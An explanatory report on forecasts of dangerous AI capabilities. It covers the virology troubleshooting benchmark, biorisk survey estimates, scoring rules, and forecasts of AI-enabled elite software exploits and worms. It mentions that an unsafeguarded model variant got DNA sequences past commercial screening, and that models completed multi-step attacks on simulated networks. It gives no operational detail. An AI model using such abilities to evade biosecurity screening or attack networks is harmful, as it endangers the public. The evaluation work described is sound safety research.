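# Expert and superforecaster predictions of dangerous AI capabilities, and how accurate they have been

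## What is forecast, who forecasts it, and how a forecast is scored

People who study AI risk have tried to predict when AI systems will be able to help someone cause mass harm, usually by surveying biologists, security specialists, and generalists who have predicted other things well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most respondents expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

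A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, like that one, meant to trigger concern or action once a model reaches it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies under which specific dangerous abilities trigger stricter precautions. A company that expects a model to reach a threshold in 2032 will have its safeguards ready at a different time from one that expects it next spring, so a forecast that is wrong by five years or more matters. It is harder to say how far such an error should lower trust in forecasters.

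### Test scores, help to people, and harm

Some forecasts in this field are about a score on a test. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for instance, measures how well a person or a model solves practical problems in virology experiments, and anyone with the test and the model can settle a forecast about it quickly. Other forecasts are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other tools alone. To settle these, researchers have to run an experiment in which they recruit people, give AI to only some of them, and wait for the results. Still others are about harm in the world, such as the probability that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

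High scores do not guarantee uplift. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The testing did not establish that novices would get such help, either. When one team did run an experiment on novices, the median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks, and 5% did, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

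The same forecasters also expected the risk of harm to rise by a smaller factor than uplift. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a later trial found novices five times as successful with AI as without it, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI in general. They separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment, and both from measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The lag is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities, since a few people with access may do damage long before most people use the system.

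### The people who answer

A domain expert is a forecaster chosen for knowledge of a field, such as virology or cybersecurity. Experts know what the tasks involve, but usually nobody has checked how accurate their probabilities are. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, acknowledge that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the AI researchers they surveyed. In earlier work, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on political and economic events, and reported in 2005 that they were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that these experts had little incentive to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

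A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015, in which teams put probabilities on hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite groups that worked together the next year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose panel includes 60 superforecasters, applies the label to anyone who reached that top 2% and to people whom the company Good Judgment Inc. later admitted for high accuracy in its open online tournament.

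Luck does not explain why some people qualify as superforecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% if results were pure luck. But they were tested on questions that closed within a year, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities are often further in the future, and the disputed probabilities are often below 10%. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether forecasting skill or knowledge of the field should weigh more in forecasts of human-level AI.

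All these people are also volunteers, which introduces another bias. Murphy and colleagues compared the experts they invited with those who responded. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. (Effective altruism is a movement for doing good as efficiently as possible, and the researchers defined the category broadly enough to include anyone working on AI safety.) Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Weighting the answers to correct these imbalances changed the overall results very little, but weights can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded. If people who expect fast progress are more likely to answer surveys but don't differ from others in any recorded trait, weighting can't correct for that.

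Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues recount that when researchers asked AI specialists about machines that outperform humans at every task, the median date was 2047, but when they asked about "full automation of labor", it was 2116.

### The forms a question takes

The simplest question to forecast is the year in which a model will first have a given capability. A forecaster usually answers with a median, the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Whoever reports the survey then takes the median of those answers. A headline of "2030" is therefore a median of medians, which hides both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement among forecasters. For example, one forecaster with a median of 2030 may think 2026 quite possible, while another with the same median is nearly sure that nothing will happen before 2029.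 In Murphy and colleagues' panel, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between people and about half from each person's own uncertainty.

A forecast is more informative when it gives a probability by a stated date. Dan Mayland, the professional superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 2% mostly reflects the prize rules. The question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute must wait at least two years after publication. A proof published in 2026 therefore cannot count before 2028, and a low forecast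 for 2027 could prove correct even if AI had already solved one of the problems.

For forecasts of quantities, and often of dates, researchers ask for a range, typically the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster whose 25th percentile is 2028 thinks there is a 25% chance that the event will happen by then.

A conditional forecast predicts one thing assuming that another has happened. The median expert in the virology survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions to decision-makers because an unconditional probability doesn't show whether a policy would change it. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect the help such a model would give an attacker, and part may reflect what its arrival would imply about the pace of AI in general. The two numbers alone don't show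 how much each contributes. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast can be scored only after it is resolved, which means settling the question by a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, forecasters who seem to be wrong can use two classic excuses that Tetlock and colleagues describe: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Vague wording also helps them avoid being proved wrong, since "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%.

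A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. It is also not enough on its own. Someone who gives each of ten events a 70% chance, and sees seven of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished those seven from the other three.

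The Brier score is sensitive to both failings. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who said 70% ten times scores 0.09 on each of the seven events that happened (0.3 squared) and 0.49 on each of the three that did not (0.7 squared), for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who said 90% for the seven and 10% for the three scores 0.01 on each. Real scores fall between these two. Kokotajlo reports a score of 0.14 for the best forecaster in the second year of the IARPA tournament. That figure uses an older version of the measure, which gives scores twice as large for yes-or-no questions, so it is equivalent to about 0.07 here.

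A forecaster cannot improve her expected score by stating a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes an event has probability p but states q. Her expected score is then p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and Murphy and colleagues base their panel's accuracy prizes on such rules.

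Forecasts given as ranges have their own proper scoring rules. The most common one penalizes larger misses more, and the penalty also depends on the direction of the miss. If the event comes before a forecaster's 25th-percentile year, she loses 0.75 points for each year of error; if it comes after, she loses 0.25. The penalty is larger for an early arrival because she gave it only a one-in-four chance.

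Forecasts of harm are almost impossible to check in any of these ways. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. The forecasts differ by a factor of five, but their scores differ by only about 0.0002. Waiting does not help much either, because an event with a 1.5% annual chance happens about once in 67 years.

### One early arrival, and several

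If a forecaster gives a threshold a 10% chance of being reached by the end of 2025, and it is reached, her Brier score on that question is 0.81, which is very poor. But if her 10% forecasts are calibrated, one in ten of them will end this way, and her average score over the ten will be a respectable 0.09. One early arrival is therefore not enough to tell whether she was unlucky or wrong, but it is some evidence. If a colleague gave the same event a 50% chance, five times hers, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now favour the colleague by five to one.

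Often an observer cannot do even this, because the forecaster gave only a median date. A forecaster whose median is 2030 may have given 2025 a 10% chance or a 1% chance. If it was 1%, the observer should favour the colleague by fifty to one.

Several early arrivals are much stronger evidence than one. If four events are independent and each has a 10% chance, all four happen once in 10,000 cases, and the observer's odds in favour of the colleague grow to 625 to one. Something similar has already happened to superforecasters. In 2022 they gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to results that AI went on to achieve on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Multiplied together, those probabilities come to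 about one in 32,000.

However, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent, and AI thresholds are not. Developers train one general system for many tasks, so a model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at reading, biology and code. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced that o3 had matched the virologists, it thought AI had likely also met a second threshold in the same survey, on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

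As a made-up example, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast and a 90% chance that it is ordinary. Each of four thresholds has a 70% chance of arriving early if progress is fast and about a 3.3% chance if it is ordinary, which gives each a 10% chance overall. The chance that all four arrive early is then about 1 in 42, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the thresholds were independent.

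A forecaster who misses four thresholds in quick succession may therefore have made one mistake, about the pace of AI progress, that was counted against her four times. The misses are then weaker evidence against her judgment about virology or hacking, but they still give reason to doubt her date for the next threshold, which depends on the same view of the pace.

Scoring only the thresholds that models have already reached will make forecasters look too slow, even if their dates are right on average. If a group forecasts a set of thresholds for around 2030, any that a model reaches by 2026 are necessarily early, while the ones that will turn out late are still open. A fair score also counts the thresholds that no model has reached. The virology survey covered thirteen capability scenarios, so when the institute reported that one had arrived early and a second probably had, the score should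 have included the other eleven.

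## Forecasts of expert-level virology troubleshooting

Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the virology survey in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They ran it for the Forecasting Research Institute with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Respondents predicted when AI would reach a range of capabilities and estimated how much each would add to the risk of a large epidemic. Researchers can check the dates against what later models do. They can't check the risk estimates as directly, but comparing them with one another and with a later panel's answers helps.

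### The survey

The researchers surveyed 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME magazine. They recruited the experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only, and 8 in laboratory biology only. No one was invited for their knowledge of AI models, though the workshop attendees had presumably been following them.

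The thirteen scenarios were possible results of an AI evaluation. They included the VCT result, strong answers to long-form questions, and AI enabling 10%, or 50%, of non-experts to make living influenza virus. For the risk estimates, respondents assumed that the evaluation took place in the first quarter of 2026 and gave the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

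Most experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters anticipated the VCT result.

The medians allow a rough estimate of how likely respondents thought an early arrival was. Suppose a respondent in January 2025 gave a median of the end of 2030 and assumed that AI had the same chance of reaching the threshold each month until it did so. She then gave it about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold within three months. If her median was the end of 2035, the chance was under 2%. Anyone who expected steady progress towards a distant goal would have given a lower chance still.

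### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

Much of what virologists need to know isn't in textbooks. They learn it from colleagues, often by showing them a picture of a failed experiment and asking what to try next. Götting, Donoughe and colleagues from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC built the VCT to measure that kind of knowledge.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how its team made the test. They recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six), partly at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. Sixty-eight of these virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed any question that non-experts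 could answer with a web search, which left 322, of which 221 include an image. The questions cover virology methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, along with closely related ones, but the team left out a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Donoughe described to Chow the general form of a question. A researcher has been growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Something has gone wrong, and the task is to identify the most likely problem.

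The team tested each virologist only on questions in their stated specialties that they had not written or reviewed. The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, but still averaged only 22.1%.

That is a strikingly low score for specialists in their own specialties. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer in the key is a consensus among a few virologists, which a single virologist is worse at finding than the team had expected. It suggests that models do better because they have learned from writings scattered across the whole field. Errors in the key may also explain some of the gap, since the team noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with it.

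### The best of five teams, and o3

Survey respondents had to predict when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, which is a higher bar than one virologist's score. Members of a team can pool what they know, and the best of five teams will usually be better than a typical one. If the five teams were drawn at random from all such teams, the best would rank at the 83rd percentile on average. Its rank would vary with luck, with about a one-in-three chance that none of the five came from the top fifth.

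After the survey showed how much weight experts gave to this threshold, the researchers ran the comparison with teams to find out how far away it was. They found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of individual virologists on the questions matched to their specialties.

o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average virologist's score, but by the test's answer key it still got more than half the questions wrong. Someone who relied on it for problems this hard would have received a wrong answer more often than not, though a typical specialist would have been wrong even more often.

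The evidence is weaker for the second threshold, on long-form questions, because the Forecasting Research Institute reported only its judgment. For the VCT, the researchers could compare a model's score with the scores of people who had taken the same test. It therefore makes sense to count the second threshold as probably met rather than as resolved.

AI did reach the VCT threshold early, but the VCT was not a random choice from the thirteen thresholds for a quick check. Donoughe worked on both the survey and the test, and his team had sent the test's results to the leading AI companies months before publishing them in April 2025. The researchers therefore had good reason to suspect that this threshold was close, and no such reason is known for most of the others.

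### Did respondents misjudge the future or the present?

TIME reported that respondents did not know SecureBio was testing models on the VCT while they were answering. A very diligent respondent might have found signs of the testing, because Anthropic had put some results in its system cards, the technical documents it issues with new models, and xAI had acknowledged the research in a risk framework published in February 2025. But no one had yet published the comparison between models and virologists.

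It would have surprised most of the forecasters that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, had passed the median virologist in February 2024, ten months before the survey opened. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports results for several models that were on sale while the survey ran. OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the virologists, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 as the survey was starting, outperformed 89%.

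A respondent who believed that models still performed well below an ordinary virologist could reasonably have answered "after 2030". If she had known o1's result, that answer would have been hard to defend, because she would have had to believe either that the best of five teams was far better than a virologist at the 89th percentile or that progress was about to slow sharply.

Recent progress showed no sign of slowing. Between June and October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the test rose from 26.9% to 33.6% across successive versions, or about 1.7 points a month. At that pace, a model starting from o1's 35% in December would have reached o3's score in a little over five months, and OpenAI got there in a little over four. Two versions of one company's model are weak evidence of a trend, but a forecaster who extrapolated from them would have been off by only weeks.

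So most of the error seems to have been about what models could already do. Virologists themselves were poorly placed to notice it. After the VCT was finished, SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make their laboratory work more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But when asked whether they currently used such models in their work, all of them said no. These were not the survey's respondents, but they were in the same profession at about the same time.

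*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. That conclusion was about risk rather than test scores, and it may well have been fair given the evidence at the time. Still, a careful respondent who read the paper that month would hardly have concluded that AI was about to match a top team of virologists.

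Respondents may also have overrated the virologists. The researchers had not yet tested the teams, so respondents had to guess how well the teams would score as well as how soon AI would match them. Even the people who built the VCT had expected individual experts to score higher than they did. A respondent with an accurate view of AI could still have given too late a date because she imagined a stronger human team.

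The respondents' ignorance of current scores excuses only part of their error. They should have allowed for the possibility that a model had already passed the threshold without anyone having checked. A forecaster who gave that possibility even a 15% chance would have looked far better in April 2025, and could still have kept a median of 2030 for the case in which no model had passed.

### The risk estimates

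The VCT result raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, and some of the other capabilities brought rises of similar size. The superforecasters' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

These figures depend on the mistaken dates. Take a respondent who held both of the experts' median views. Her 0.3% had to average over two possibilities, that AI would pass the VCT threshold by early 2026 and that it would not. If she gave the first a probability of p, then

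0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

where r is the risk if AI fell short. Since r cannot be negative, p cannot have been more than 20%. If p was 5%, then r was about 0.24%. Now suppose that she had seen the scores of current models and raised p to 90%, while changing nothing else. Her overall estimate would have been about 1.4%. The low baseline was in part a forecast that AI would not get there in time, and once AI had got there, her own stated views committed her to something near 1.5%.

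TIME drew this conclusion in the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". It follows from the experts' answers only if they had the AI of 2025 in mind. Most of them expected AI to reach the threshold in the 2030s, so they may have pictured a system with many other abilities, perhaps one that could plan and supervise a whole project, and estimated the risk from that system. But o3 reached the threshold without all the other abilities they may have imagined.

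A later survey offers some evidence on whether specialists changed their minds. Parry and colleagues began work on it in August 2025, after o3 had matched the top team, and surveyed mostly the same kinds of specialists, along with 30 superforecasters. The median forecaster still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. The question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion or more, which should if anything have raised the figure. Among those who answered again after learning that AI gave novices little help in a randomized laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2%. Either many of the forecasters had not heard about the VCT result, or they had and did not think it made the risk five times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to put its questions to the original experts again, which would be a more direct test.

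The experts' estimates also seem inconsistent with each other. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, but 1.5% if AI got a good score on a written test, which is much further from an actual weapon. Medians of 46 people are imprecise, and a person may think that o3-like advice would help trained biologists more than novices. Even so, it is hard to believe both numbers at once. They fit better with a group that found any strong result alarming and raised its estimate to a little above 1% each time.

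In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti used a different method, converting the results of capability tests into estimates of harm, and reached figures of a similar size. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty. These results give some support to the survey's order of magnitude, but the support is not independent because Righetti worked on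 both.

Estimates this small can still matter to a government. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, and the survey counts only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so the rise amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Righetti's figure is larger mostly because it allows for epidemics that kill many more than 100,000 people.

### What safeguards would do

The same respondents thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help, the experts' median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed two sets of measures. Under the first, AI developers would keep their most capable models proprietary, rather than letting anyone download them, and would protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering a request it should refuse). Under the second, major economies would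 require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request. In 2025 no law required these companies to check a sequence before posting the DNA to the customer.

A safeguard on the model limits advice and screening limits materials, so someone who gets past one still has to get past the other. That is a good reason to expect the two together to reduce risk much more than either alone. Based on the experts' numbers, the pair would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk.

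Later testing showed that model safeguards and sequence screening are less separate than they look, because a model without its safeguards can help defeat the screening. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in mid-2026 (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). In one test, a version without the training to refuse dangerous requests found a way to get sequences past a commercial screening program on most attempts, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The version with its safeguards refused the task.

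Safeguards on models also vary in strength. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts after its limited release, while the best models on the same evaluation refuse more than 90%. The respondents' 0.4% forecast assumed that such measures were in place, and their answers don't show how much of the benefit would remain if the measures were only partly implemented.

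### A written test and laboratory work

A virologist might object that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists only on a written test. Working with cells and viruses takes manual skill that comes with practice. A beginner may not notice that an experiment has failed, and may not be able to describe the failure well enough to ask a useful question.

SecureBio agrees that a person needs knowledge and experience to ask the sort of question the VCT contains. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can take a beginner a long way, and that the VCT covers the point at which virologists think a person is most likely to get stuck without an experienced adviser. The test's makers also stress that it contains standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes, so a high score does not by itself measure danger. An article in AI Frontiers argues that the test is a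 reasonable stand-in for useful skill because its questions come from real problems at the bench. Models were also close to experts on two other tests of laboratory protocols. On one, ProtocolQA, o3 scored 78% against an expert average of 79%.

The reply is convincing that the questions cover practical matters and that good answers to them would probably be of some use. It is less convincing that the people who receive those answers would do better in a laboratory. ProtocolQA is also a written test, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of laboratory performance. SecureBio said at the time that follow-up studies would examine whether AI improved results there, and novices in the later randomized trial got little help from it.

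Causing an epidemic also takes much more than a working experiment. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends that researchers study the whole chain, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, instead of relying on tests of what a model knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer issued with a new model, similarly treats the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from beginning to end.

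This objection doesn't make the respondents' predicted date any more accurate, because the researchers asked when AI would beat a team of virologists on a particular written test, and AI did so within months. The objection does bear on the 1.5%, because respondents were estimating how much more dangerous the world would be if AI passed the test. If passing gives a beginner less practical help than they assumed, 1.5% is too high, and it would be too high even if they had predicted the date correctly.

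### Scores since 2025

Models have kept improving. *Biological weapons development*, from the tracker TakeOverBench, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 48% on the VCT. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in mid-2026. By then it had also scored higher than any human expert on each of the four sets of difficult biology research questions that SecureBio tested it on, which included the VCT. Current models are well above the survey's threshold, which was to match the best of five teams.

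In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025.

A difference of a few points between the VCT scores of a 2025 model and a 2026 model may be partly due to changes in the questions. The original test had 322 questions, 221 of them with images. The version used for Beam in November 2026 had 279, 172 of them with images. The text-only part had grown from 101 questions to 107, while the part with images had shrunk by almost a quarter. The human baseline has barely changed, however. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part, close to the original 22.1% for the whole test.

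Refusals also distort scores, because counting them as wrong answers makes a model look less knowledgeable than it is. SecureBio found that on two of its other biology tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions. SecureBio therefore corrects for refusals, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off.

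The VCT may soon stop distinguishing between good models. A SecureBio researcher said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that models had largely saturated many biology tests, leaving little room to improve. A model that scores 54% on the VCT may have less room to improve than that score suggests, because some of the questions it misses may have disputable official answers. SecureBio has moved on to harder material with its World-Class Bio test, whose questions draw on narrow expertise that very few people anywhere have. On that test GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68%, about nine points more than the model before it.

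## Forecasts of advanced hacking ability

The nearest cybersecurity equivalent to the virology survey is a much smaller one in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). It asked security specialists and superforecasters when AI would enable moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful class of software exploit. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. About three months after the last replies came in, Anthropic announced a model that made both dates look too late. The announcement doesn't mean AI has reached the threshold, and Halstead and Righetti do not think it has.

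### Elite exploits and the threshold

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti were interested in exploits because of worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers without further help from the attacker. Two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, made data unusable on hundreds of thousands of computers and did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively, by the authors' estimates. Both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Both worms appeared within two months of the leak.

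Individual hackers used to launch worms regularly. Around 2003 software companies began to improve their defences, and in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, the only worms after 2009 are the two that used leaked exploits. They infer that writing the exploit is the hard part of making a worm, and that many people would release one if they had the exploit. The experts and superforecasters broadly agreed about the difficulty, and many thought writing the exploit was at least ten times harder than the rest of the work.

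An exploit counts as "elite" if it runs the attacker's code on a remote computer, needs no action from the victim, gives at least an administrator's control, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. The Elite Exploit Uplift threshold is met if a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers (individual professionals), each working alone and full-time for three months, to find the necessary flaws and write such exploits. Based on the survey, Halstead and Righetti estimate there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000. They count about five states in the top class of attacker.

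The researchers also told respondents to assume by default that the models were open-weight (anyone can download, run and modify them) and had no safeguards, an assumption that turned out to be very important.

### Who answered

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid them roughly $700 each on average. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied, though two of the experts answered a shortened version. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts replied. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were available and easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. Everyone received a 16-page summary of the argument about worms, which left out the authors' own probabilities. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another.

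The report's summary gives medians of 2031 and 2029, but its later discussion of the first wave gives 2032 and 2030, and Halstead and Righetti don't explain the difference. With eight or fewer respondents, one person changing their answer can move a median by a year, so it matters little which pair is right. The small sample also makes the two-year gap between experts and superforecasters weak evidence of a general difference between the two groups.

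### From the threshold to expected damage

Respondents also estimated how much the threshold would add to the risk of worms, partly through a simple model. Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiply the chance that its members are able to launch a data-destroying worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would be willing. If p₁ to p₅ are the results, the chance of at least one attack is

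1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and the expected damage is that chance multiplied by the cost of an attack.

For example, using made-up numbers, suppose only the two classes of state can launch a worm, and each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of an attack that year is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If AI makes individual professionals capable too, and that class has a 10% chance, the total rises to about 19%. For a worm that causes $10 billion in damage, this adds nearly $1 billion a year to expected damage. The real estimates were an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty.

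Halstead and Righetti also asked forecasters to estimate the risk directly, since the model might have left something out. The median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if AI had reached the threshold. Median expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. These forecasts are conditional on a result that no study produced at the end of 2025, so nobody can score them.

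These multiples are similar to the one in the virology survey, where the median expert's risk estimate rose fivefold if AI matched the best team. Virus outbreaks and computer worms have little in common, so the similarity may partly reflect how people answer when asked to imagine that a known barrier is gone. The sizes of the two effects are therefore weaker evidence than their direction.

The median respondents in both groups thought that keeping models proprietary, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks, would reduce the risk compared with open release, and that giving trusted defenders a four-month head start would also reduce it. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of these effects. They mostly expected safeguards to stop the less skilled attackers, the group the threshold describes.

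### What models did in 2026

When the survey began, and still in early 2026, models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working exploits. Halstead and Righetti describe a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice, in an environment that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Given the same flaws, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits.

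The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the trend in more detail using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons from a set of self-contained hacking exercises. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. At an 80% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

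In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above both trends.

A revision like this can move a forecast by years. Suppose a superforecaster thought in July 2025 that models would reach the threshold once they could handle tasks 64 times as long, which takes six doublings. At 8 months per doubling, models would get there in July 2029, close to the superforecasters' median. At 4.7 months, they would get there in November 2027. The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but anyone who did would have been wrong by almost two years, even if she had been right about how hard the threshold was.

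AISI's tasks were too short to show where Mythos Preview would start to fail. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time. AISI also capped how much text a model could process on each task, which understates what models can do. Still, leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. AISI warns that none of this shows when AI will reach any particular threshold.

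### Simulated networks

The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment. A later version of the model, which AISI received soon afterward, finished The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten.

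The two ranges were easier targets than a real company because they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

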